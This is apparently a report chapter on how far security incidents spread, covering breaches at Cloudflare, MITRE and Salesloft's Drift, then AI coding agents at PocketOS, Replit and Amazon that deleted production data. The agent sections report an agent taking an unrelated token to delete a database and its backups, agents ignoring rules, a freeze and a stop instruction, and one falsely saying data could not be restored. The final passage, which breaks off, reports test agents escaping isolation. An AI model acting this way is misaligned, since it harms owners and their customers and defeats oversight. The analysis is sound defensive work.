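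The intruder began testing the stolen credentials on 14 November and got into the wiki and bug tracker the next day. Over the following week they opened 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million tickets. They also viewed 120 of 11,904 source code repositories and made archive copies of 76. The intruder chose this small share carefully. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about getting round multifactor authentication and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Almost all of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, logins, remote access or the way Cloudflare manages its systems.

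Cloudflare could not tell whether the archives had left its server, so it assumed they had. A few of the archives contained encrypted credentials, which it replaced immediately. LastPass had also lost an encrypted credential along with its source code, but put off replacing it.

### What stopped the intruder at Cloudflare

Prince and colleagues believed the intruder wanted lasting access to Cloudflare's global network. The intruder tried to get into the systems Cloudflare uses to build and release software, configure the network and raise alerts, and failed each time. The company credited its access controls, firewall rules and hardware login keys, but did not say which of them stopped each attempt.

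A hardware login key is a small device that an employee must have at hand to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Zaman and colleagues wrote that these keys had stopped an earlier attack through Okta in 2022. The keys may also explain why the intruder could not log in to Okta or to Cloudflare's own dashboard on 14 November. They did not protect the four leaked credentials, because an application logs in with nobody present to use a key. AI agents often log in this way too, so a company that gives all its employees hardware keys may not have restricted its agents at all.

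The intruder needed the Moveworks token to pass Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to get into the Atlassian systems. Requiring two separate identities helped less than it might have, because the same breach at Okta had exposed both credentials.

The clearest case of containment by design was the cloud environment behind the app marketplace. The intruder got in with a working credential, but Cloudflare had given that environment no access to the global network and kept no customer data there. In the notation of the first section, C(h) was about equal to c(h). An intruder with more time or skill would also have been contained, unless they found a connection that Cloudflare didn't know about.

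It is harder to tell whether design or luck stopped the attempt on a data centre in São Paulo. On 22 November the intruder tried to get from the Atlassian server into a console server with access to the data centre, which Cloudflare had not yet put into service. Prince and colleagues attributed the attempt to an access rule that Cloudflare was not enforcing. Something else evidently blocked the intruder, but they did not say what. It may have been a second barrier that Cloudflare had put there for this purpose, in which case the design worked even though one part of it had failed, or it may have been a lucky side effect of the data centre being unfinished.

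Cloudflare detected the intruder late but then responded quickly. At 15:58 on Thanksgiving, 23 November, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. The security team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. By then the intruder had been in the Atlassian systems for eight days. They had created a fake employee account a week earlier, apparently without anyone noticing, and had installed remote-control software on the server. The last sign of them came at 10:44 the next morning, almost 19 hours after the alert, and Cloudflare removed the software about an hour later.

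Detection therefore came too late to protect the documents and source code, but it may have prevented whatever the intruder planned to do with them. Cloudflare's barriers had held for nine days, but the intruder had just collected material on its backups and remote access, and might have found a way past those barriers with a few more months on the server.

### The cost of checking that nothing had spread

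On 27 November Cloudflare redirected much of its technical staff to an effort it called "Code Red", which lasted until 5 January. They replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. Cloudflare also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. They found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare still replaced it. Ranee Bray, chief of staff of the security team, said on Cloudflare TV's *Teamwork for Internet security* (2024) that the effort had also involved finance, communications and human resources.

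Cloudflare responded this way to an incident it considered very limited. The expected-harm formula in the first section counts a contained incident as c(h), the harm from losing that system alone. For Cloudflare's wiki, bug tracker and source code, that figure would leave out most of this work. An owner who discovers an intruder usually can't tell at first whether the trouble has spread, and has to investigate even if it hasn't. The owner would have to do the same if an AI agent had used credentials nobody expected it to find.

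As part of Code Red, Cloudflare improved the barriers themselves by physically separating its test and staging systems, which suggests that the existing separation was weaker than it wanted. Staging systems are where engineers rehearse a release before customers get it.

Cloudflare told investors in its annual filing that it did not believe past incidents had materially affected the company (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC*, 2024). That judgement is about the business and reveals little about where an intruder went. Microsoft told its regulator much the same in January 2024, before reporting that its intruder had reached source code.

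### MITRE's research network

MITRE (2024) announced on 19 April that a foreign state had broken into NERVE, an unclassified network that it and its partners use for research and prototyping. The intruder used two flaws that Ivanti had not yet fixed in its remote access appliance, a device that lets people connect to a network from outside. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, said attackers had compromised more than 1,700 organisations through this product.

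SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* reported that MITRE first dated the attack to early January, but later dated the first evidence of it to 31 December 2023. By 5 January the intruder controlled NERVE's virtual machine infrastructure, the software that runs many simulated computers on shared hardware. Whoever controls this software can generally control those computers too. The intruder copied data out on 19 January. MITRE discovered the intrusion in April, at least three months after it began and ten weeks after the data was taken.

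The flaws let the intruder bypass multifactor authentication, and MITRE's response when they became public did not stop the intruder either. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED*, MITRE said it had followed official advice to upgrade, replace and harden the appliance, but had not detected the intruder's movement into its virtual machines. No one could have followed that advice before the flaws became public on 10 January, and by then the intruder was already well past the appliance. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) described how the intruder had also created virtual machines that did not appear in the management system's inventory.

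The intruder did not get from NERVE into MITRE's corporate network. Lex Crumpton, a MITRE researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *MITRE Network Intrusion* (2024), said the intruder sent a test signal to one of MITRE's domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a network. The intruder then tried and failed to move into MITRE's systems. According to SecurityWeek, the intruder attempted to spread between mid-February and mid-March.

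MITRE didn't know about the intruder until April, so its security team can't have stopped them in February and March. Something between the two networks probably did. This makes MITRE better evidence than Cloudflare that separating networks can contain an intruder nobody has noticed, although MITRE revealed less about how the separation worked. Firewall rules may have blocked the connection, or the corporate network may have rejected the credentials the intruder had collected in NERVE. The intruder may also have already taken what they wanted in January and not tried very hard after that.

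NERVE may have been more important than the term "research network" suggests. The Stack's *MITRE attack strikes a NERVE after Ivanti to VMware pivot* described it as hosting a development environment for all branches of the US military and their weapons systems. If so, the intruder could have done serious damage without leaving NERVE. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, commented on the breach by asking readers whether they had networks they had judged low risk, and whether they were confident they could secure them.

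### What containment by design looks like

A network contains an intrusion by design if its barriers would hold against someone with a valid login and plenty of time, even if nobody noticed them. Cloudflare's marketplace environment met the login condition, since the intruder had a working credential for it and still could not get any further. The boundary around NERVE met the time condition for about three months. An alert that brings a security team within minutes also helps, but it can't protect anything an intruder can reach before it goes off.

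Clancy's recommendation after the breach was micro-segmentation, which means dividing a network into small parts and controlling the traffic between them. *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network*, a laboratory study from the SANS Technology Institute, compares three ways to arrange a typical older company network:

- **Flat:** machines can connect to one another with few restrictions.
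- **Allow-listed:** machines can make only the connections that their services depend on.
- **Role-aware:** the network also restricts the routes that administrators use to manage machines.

The documentation server from the first section shows why the last of these matters. An allow-list would stop it from contacting the customer database directly but would have to permit its connection to the build server, so an intruder or an agent could still reach the database in two steps, using only approved connections. To close that route without changing the token, an administrator would need a rule that stops the documentation server from managing the build server.

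Google Cloud gives similar advice on protecting the kind of virtual machine infrastructure that the intruder took over at MITRE. It recommends that administrators work from specially protected workstations and that companies restrict network traffic to block lateral movement. It treats logging as a separate phase. Logs help a company find an intruder and work out afterwards where they went, but they don't stop the intruder from moving between systems.

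### How much the victims' reports can establish

Both accounts come from the organisations that suffered the intrusions. Cloudflare sells the security tools it credited with limiting the damage, and its executives presented the outcome as an example of what those tools can do. But Cloudflare also brought in CrowdStrike, whose independent investigation found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. CrowdStrike also worked on MITRE's investigation, which MITRE later declared complete while a federal criminal investigation continued.

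A victim's report of "no evidence" that an intruder reached a system is more convincing if the victim would probably have detected it. Cloudflare's logs recorded failed attempts on several named systems, so they would probably have recorded successful ones too. MITRE had less reason for confidence in April, when it said it had no indication so far that the intruder had affected its core network or partners' systems. It had overlooked the intruder for months, and its inventory didn't show some of the intruder's machines. Crumpton said more definitely that the attempt on the corporate network had failed, but only later, after MITRE had reconstructed much of what happened.

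Even if both accounts are accurate, the intruders moved beyond the first system they entered. Whether the incidents were contained depends on what counts as one environment. Cloudflare's was contained if its wiki, bug tracker and source code system count as one environment; otherwise it spread within the organisation. MITRE's was contained if the whole of NERVE counts as one. But NERVE was a shared network, and MITRE said it had notified "affected parties" without identifying them. If the stolen data included partners' files, the intrusion harmed outsiders even though the intruder never touched their systems.

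Whether an incident counts as contained also depends on where the researcher starts. The Cloudflare intrusion began in Okta's customer support system, and TechTarget reported that the same breach had also let the intruder impersonate users at two other security companies, BeyondTrust and 1Password. A researcher who started from Cloudflare's report might count the incident as contained, but one who started from Okta's would have to count it as spread to others.

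## The Drift chat agent and its customers' data, 2025

In August 2025 Cloudflare again lost data through a supplier, this time the one that provided Drift, the AI chat agent on its website. Drift greets visitors to a company's website and passes likely buyers to its sales staff. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had bought Drift the year before. An intruder got into Drift's systems and took the credentials that connected it to its customers' records, which put hundreds of companies at risk.

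### A marketing tool with the access of a data integration

Salesloft's marketplace listing for Drift describes a tool that adjusts its greeting for visitors who arrive from a sales email and helps staff follow up afterwards. Few people would call this critical. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and restored it on 16 September, so customers' websites had no Drift chat window for eleven days. That loss is a fair measure of how critical the tool was declared to be.

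Drift was more useful to sales staff if it knew who the visitors were, so customers connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Some also connected it to their email. An answer in G2's *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?*, apparently from someone who worked on Drift, lists contacts, sales leads and chat conversations among the records Drift could add to Salesforce. Drift could also read accounts and sales opportunities, but not change them.

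Such a connection can have much broader permissions than its features need. Vanta, a compliance software company, warns customers that its Salesforce connection can read and write whatever the employee who approves it can. It recommends connecting through a separate user with only the necessary permissions. The access each Drift customer allowed is mostly not public. But Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder used Drift's credential to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases, which a tool for greeting visitors has no obvious need to read. Cloudflare later advised other companies not to use administrator accounts for suppliers.

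### From a code account to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and published its findings in what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June 2025 and copied several repositories. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google's threat intelligence group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder used these tokens to export data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August.

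| Control of | Could lead to | Through |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's code account | Drift's cloud environment | Unpublished, possibly credentials in the code |
| Drift's cloud environment | Customers' Salesforce accounts | Tokens that customers had approved |
| Customers' Salesforce accounts | Other systems, including those of the customers' own clients | Credentials that people had typed into records |

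How the intruder got from the code account to Drift's cloud environment is the least certain step. In SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), Jared Atkinson attributes it to access keys stored in the code, but acknowledges filling some gaps with informed speculation. His explanation is plausible, since Mandiant found that the intruder had searched for secrets, and the clean-up included replacing secrets found in the code. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the code account.

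The intruder searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud service keys, so Larsen and colleagues judged that the main aim was to get more credentials. They did not report how many of these, if any, the intruder later used.

Salesloft's main product ran separately from Drift. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there and confirmed that the separation worked. Anyone who had assessed Salesloft's internal network beforehand might have correctly concluded that trouble in Drift would not spread to the main product, but the harm spread to customers instead. Salesforce still temporarily disconnected the main product as a precaution, which made it less useful even though the intruder had barely touched it.

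Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts tend to drop the word "potentially", including Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), which says the attackers compromised 700 organisations. No confirmed total is public, and some of the 700 may have lost little or nothing. As with the Okta breach, the classification also depends on whether a researcher starts with the vendor, Salesloft, where this was one incident that spread to other organisations, or with the customers, where it could look like several hundred incidents that each stayed within one company's Salesforce account.

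Salesloft's first notices understated the breach, as Microsoft's and LastPass's had. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August Google's researchers warned that the intruder might have any token stored in Drift, and reported that the intruder had used some on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Nobody had notified Elastic, a software company, that the breach affected it, but it investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce records were safe but that Drift's email connection had exposed one of its email accounts.

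### What customers had pasted into support tickets

Cloudflare handles customer support through Salesforce. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent part of the next few days learning how the support system worked. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They did not get any attachments, and Cloudflare found no sign that they entered its other systems.

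Most of the stolen text was contact details and ordinary correspondence. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send it passwords or keys, but a customer trying to fix a broken website may send support a log or configuration that contains a key. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let customers' software make changes to their Cloudflare services. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

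The tickets may well have contained more credentials than the search found, because it looked for those that Cloudflare had issued. A customer could have pasted a password for another company's service, which Cloudflare might not have recognised and could not have replaced. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had ever shared in a ticket as compromised.

This was a separate misjudgement from the one about Drift's access. A company that knew exactly which records Drift could read might still have approved the connection, because support tickets sound routine. Companies usually judge a database's sensitivity by what they designed it to hold, but a free-text field holds whatever people type into it, and the company may not find out what that is until it has a reason to search. As with the passwords that customers had emailed to Microsoft, every key a customer pasted into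 a ticket made the security of that customer's own systems depend on Cloudflare's support records. Atkinson wrote more generally that Salesforce had come to work as a broker of credentials because people used it that way.

Cloudflare had already experienced this problem as a customer in October 2023, through the session token in its support ticket to Okta. Bradbury (2023), Okta's security chief, emphasised in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that the support system was separate from Okta's production service. That was true, but it could not protect customers whose files were in the support system. Less than two years later, Cloudflare's own support records contained 104 tokens. Knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to remove it, perhaps because a supplier can't control what its customers type. But a supplier can search tickets for credentials as they arrive,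 and the tools Cloudflare built after the theft could probably do this.

Keeping the most sensitive records elsewhere also limits the damage. HackerOne, which collects reports of security flaws in its clients' products, lost some of its Salesforce records. But it lost no data about those flaws and credited strict separation of its data, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a tracker of victims' statements.

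### Why no customer could see the whole blast radius

An administrator deciding whether to approve Drift saw one application's request for access to one company's records. As SpecterOps pointed out, most customers probably never realised that they were also trusting Salesloft's cloud environment. To assess that risk, an administrator would have had to know where Salesloft kept its tokens and which of its other systems gave access to them, and customers rarely get to inspect a supplier that closely. Salesloft knew whose tokens it held but could not easily find out what people had typed into each customer's records. Neither side had enough information to work out C(h) for Drift.

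Even a correct C(h) would have understated the problem, because it counts only the largest single loss. For a supplier that holds hundreds of customers' tokens, the total loss matters more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach of Drift would cost each of 700 customers $50,000 and that the chance of one is 1% a year. Each customer would expect to lose $500 a year, which hardly justifies a day of an engineer's time. Together they would expect to lose $350,000 a year, enough to pay for serious protection at Salesloft, and a single breach would do $35 million of damage. A customer could be right that Drift posed little risk to its own business and still be adding to a store of tokens that was well worth attacking.

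Customers also depended on their suppliers to warn them. Salesloft and Salesforce cut Drift's connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that the breach affected it until 23 August, six days after the intruder had finished copying its records. Cloudflare told its own customers on 2 September. By then, anyone whose key was in a ticket had been exposed for more than two weeks by a breach at a company they might never have heard of.

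The intruder also tried to use the Drift token of one customer, Okta, but failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta could do this without knowing anything about Salesloft's code account. CyberScoop reported that many companies don't take this precaution because it is laborious to set up by hand and needs help from every supplier. Some services don't offer the option. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in promoting such controls, but the failed attempts in its logs are good evidence that this one worked. It might not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers, since those would have come from an approved address.

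### Tokens that outlived their purpose

Some of the companies at risk no longer used Drift. SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* describes the security company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet the intruder may have used Drift's access to reach its Salesforce records. SpyCloud later told its customers that the breach had exposed data about their dealings with the company. It disconnected the token only after the incident, so the permission, like that of Microsoft's test application, had stayed active after it was no longer needed.

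A similar attack in November 2025 showed how long such tokens can last. Intruders used tokens issued to Gainsight, which makes customer relationship software. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift breach. In Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), the security executive Denis Calderone compared the sequence to a Russian nesting doll, with Salesloft's breach exposing Gainsight and Gainsight's exposing everyone else.

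The explanation is probably wrong. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Mandiant found that the newest dated from August 2023 and the oldest from October 2017. Only about 23% of them still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November 2025. Someone had therefore probably copied the set around 2023, two years before the Drift breach. Gainsight's logs went back only one year, and the investigators never established where the tokens came from. The company has an interest in ruling out a recent breach of its own systems, but the age of the tokens is hard to reconcile with Calderone's account.

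Gainsight blamed the long life of the tokens and has since made them renew every few hours. A customer who approved the connection in 2017 may have judged the risk sensibly for the records it had then, but by 2025 the same token could have given access to another eight years of records.

Drift's remaining customers now face this problem too. In March 2026 Drift's owner, Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire the product and refer customers to another supplier, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). SpyCloud's experience suggests that departing customers should revoke Drift's access themselves rather than assume it will end with the contract.

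### What the breach can show about agents

The intruder took tokens from the systems behind Drift and used them directly. The agent's own behaviour played no part in the breach, and nobody has reported that the intruder tricked it with a message or that it misunderstood an instruction. The result would have been the same if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens.

The case is therefore evidence about the access companies give agents and what happens when a supplier stores the credentials for all its customers. A developer who connects an outside company's agent to internal records should count everything a thief could do with the agent's credentials as part of the blast radius, however well the agent behaves. Safeguards that supervise the agent, such as an approval prompt or a second model that checks each action, would not have helped here, because they apply only to what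 the agent tries to do and the intruder's requests never went through Drift.

For the same reason, the breach can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse their access. That would require cases where an agent caused harm by its own choices. Some defences against token theft also wouldn't stop a mistaken agent. Okta's address restriction, for example, would have let the agent's requests through because they would have come from Drift's own servers. A narrower permission would have helped against both, since a token that could read contacts but not support cases wouldn't have given a thief or a mistaken agent access to the keys in Cloudflare's tickets.

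## Agents that damaged production systems with no attacker involved, 2025–2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, and nobody had hijacked it. The deletion resulted from steps the agent chose, whereas the Drift breach would have happened however well the agent behaved.

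### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. He wrote that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. This required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single request that took nine seconds.

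Reports disagree on the date of the incident. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) gives Saturday 25 April, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, implied in a post that it was Sunday. But Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database both give Friday 24 April.

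On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some businesses that had signed up recently no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

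Crane alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By Sunday the two men were in direct contact, and both told ABC News that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes, a small part of an outage that lasted about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

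This incident spread to others under the categories used for the earlier breaches, because the rental firms and their customers bore much of the harm. The agent itself stayed within PocketOS's Railway account, unlike the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face breach, which crossed into another organisation.

### What "staging" covered

The agent had a staging task, but the PocketOS computer it ran on also held a token for the whole Railway account, including production. A developer who gives an agent a staging task expects its mistakes to damage only staging. Abdelwahab's reply to Crane for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, likewise describes environments as a way to keep an action in one from affecting another.

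"Staging" therefore described the task but not the agent's access. An estimate of C(h), the worst harm possible through a system, should have started with what the agent could reach from the computer. Crane came close to saying this when critics accused him of blaming everyone else. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he replied, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*.

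It is less clear why the agent chose that volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Railway called it simply a production volume. If the environments did share storage, they were never properly separate, and a careful engineer clearing out staging could have made the same mistake.

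### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower options:

- **Account tokens** work across everything the account holder can reach. PocketOS had one of these.
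- **Workspace tokens** work in a single workspace, such as one team's.
- **Project tokens** work in a single project, and the owner can restrict them to one environment.
- **OAuth access** allows finer permissions but is meant for outside applications.

Crane was probably wrong that every token had full power, since Railway presumably knows its own product. But Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

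Part of Crane's complaint still holds. The workspace and project options limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab did not say they limit what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the database, but PocketOS wanted this one to manage its services' domains, probably the live ones. A token limited to production might still have been able to delete production storage. To make it safe, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only change domains.

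Excess permissions like these are easy to overlook because the owner remembers a token by the job it was created for. PocketOS thought of this one as the domain token, and Crane wrote that the company would never have stored it if it had known what else the token could do.

### Where the backups were

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Crane described them as a copy in the same blast radius as the original, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Such backups help after a bad edit or a failed update, when the volume still exists, but not when the volume itself is lost.

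Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, in case of a hardware failure or natural disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. PocketOS's data had therefore survived, but for two days Crane, who had overestimated his protection before the accident, had no way of knowing that.

How the agent deleted the data also mattered. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, so the owner could change their mind. Deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once, and an agent has little reason to use the dashboard. Within days, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to software requests too. The delay protects the data even if the agent has completely misunderstood its task, provided that someone notices the deletion in time.

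### How far a written instruction restrains an agent

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor adds its own instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the principles it had violated. Crane presented this as a confession, but Live Science cautioned that a model produces such text from patterns in its training and from the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. If an angry user asks an agent to account for a disaster, it may apologize whether or not the apology describes what happened. Railway confirmed which request the agent sent and which token it used, but nobody has confirmed why the agent sent it.

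The agent quoted two of the rules it had been given. One prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent did not technically break that rule, although whoever wrote it would surely have wanted it to apply. The other rule emphatically banned guessing, but an agent cannot easily follow it after mistaking a guess for a fact, as seems to have happened here.

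Better wording might have helped, but some agents ignore clear instructions. Crane cited a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, but they did not prevent this accident. When Railway announced its changes, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it.

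Crane stressed that he was using the best model available so that no one could reply that he should have paid for a better one. Three months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake when it confused a production environment with a test one, and backups saved only some of the data. Antipov (2026) described the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian-language report whose title quotes the agent admitting that it had destroyed a database. Better models may make such confusion rarer, but two incidents are too few to show whether they do.

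### A database deleted during a freeze at Replit

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it and posting about his progress. Nine days into the trial, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to production.

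According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the production database during development sessions, which SaaStr had not expected, so it did not need to look for a credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Unlike PocketOS, where the token crossed a boundary between staging and production, Lemkin had no boundary between development and production, so working in development did not protect his data.

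The freeze also seems to have been only an instruction. In response to complaints about it, Masad said Replit was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their live software. If Replit had already had a way to enforce a freeze, he would probably have mentioned it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state. He tried it anyway and it worked. The Stack quoted a description of the feature, according to which a rollback is meant to reverse database changes as well as code edits. SaaStr called the agent's false answer an attempt at concealment. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent, and Fortune reported that he thought the agent might not have known about the option. Either way, an owner who asks the agent that caused the damage how bad it is may get a wrong answer, and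 could give up on data that still exists.

Replit began separating development and production databases within days. According to its current documentation, a published app uses one database and the editor uses another, so changes made during development don't directly alter live data.

### Two accounts of Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours, the Financial Times reported early the next year. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

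Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China. The Standard reported that an AWS spokesperson had told Reuters the event was brief, but Amazon's rebuttal gave no duration.

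Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the changes, and called the presence of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both a role with too much access and a tool that chose to delete something. Amazon blames the role, while the sources emphasise the tool's choice. Neither side has published the logs. The sources are anonymous, and Amazon has an interest in clearing Kiro because it sells the tool.

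Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents about a later "trend of incidents" had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. It blamed an engineering team's mistake and said Amazon's systems had allowed that mistake to have "broader impact than it should have".

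If Amazon's description of the December outage is accurate, customers lost the use of one accounting tool and there was no wider damage. This may be because the role didn't have access to anything else or because Kiro's task didn't require touching anything else. It's unclear from the public accounts which explanation is right.

| Incident | What the agent was doing | What it deleted | A safeguard added afterwards |
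|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app in development | A live database | Separate development and production databases |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Making changes to an AWS system | The system's environment, according to the Financial Times | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | A production volume and its backups | A 48-hour delay on deletions requested by software |

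All three safeguards would work even if an agent ignored its instructions. The companies evidently did not want to rely on telling agents to be more careful.

### Are these ordinary access-control failures?

Amazon's defence of Kiro applies more widely. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, listed similar accidents, including an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables, and another that deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots. He concluded that these "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. That conclusion suits his employer, Prisma, which makes database software, but it is still a serious argument. Engineers were accidentally deleting production databases long before they used agents. Tighter permissions would have prevented the damage at PocketOS and Replit whatever the agents tried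 to do, and by Amazon's account the same is true of Kiro.

Some of the accidents don't involve a misleading label. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent whose owners had given it access to the production server itself, which was an obvious danger.

But access settings determine only what an agent could do. How often the access is used depends on who holds it, and companies have long relied on employees not to use most of theirs. PocketOS's token could have deleted the database at any time since its creation, but people had used it only for domains, if at all. An engineer who hit a login error in staging might also have searched for another credential, but would probably have hesitated before using one from an unrelated file to delete storage. The agent deleted the storage without asking. Its search for another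 token resembles the one in Anthropic's log.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, made a similar point. He wrote that a person running a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and that agents have "no real sense of blast radius". He added that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Abdelwahab offered no measurements, and Railway had reason to direct attention to the agent rather than to its own instant deletions. Of the three main cases, only PocketOS clearly supports him. The agents at Replit and Amazon used access they had been given for their tasks, so those cases fit Madden's description better.

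No published figures compare how often agents and engineers misuse permissions they don't need, and nobody reports the tasks agents finish without incident. Agents could be more careful than engineers on average and still generate regular reports like Crane's.

Agents could also cause more accidents than people while being just as careful, because they do more work. Suppose each task carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that whoever does it will use a spare permission to destroy something important. An engineer who completes 2,000 tasks a year has about a 2% chance of causing such an accident each year. If the company's agents complete 50,000 tasks a year with the same care, the chance rises to about 39%. These figures are invented, but Abdelwahab observed that agents on Railway work faster and take more steps than people.

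Madden's argument and Railway's therefore both support removing the spare permission, but they differ on how urgent that is. If agents are just another user, a company can reasonably leave an overpowered token for the next routine clean-up, since it has caused no trouble so far. But the token's safety record comes from years when only people could have used it, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once an agent is working on the same computer.

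## OpenAI's package server and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Each ran in its own isolated environment, but all the environments could reach a shared server that supplied them with software.

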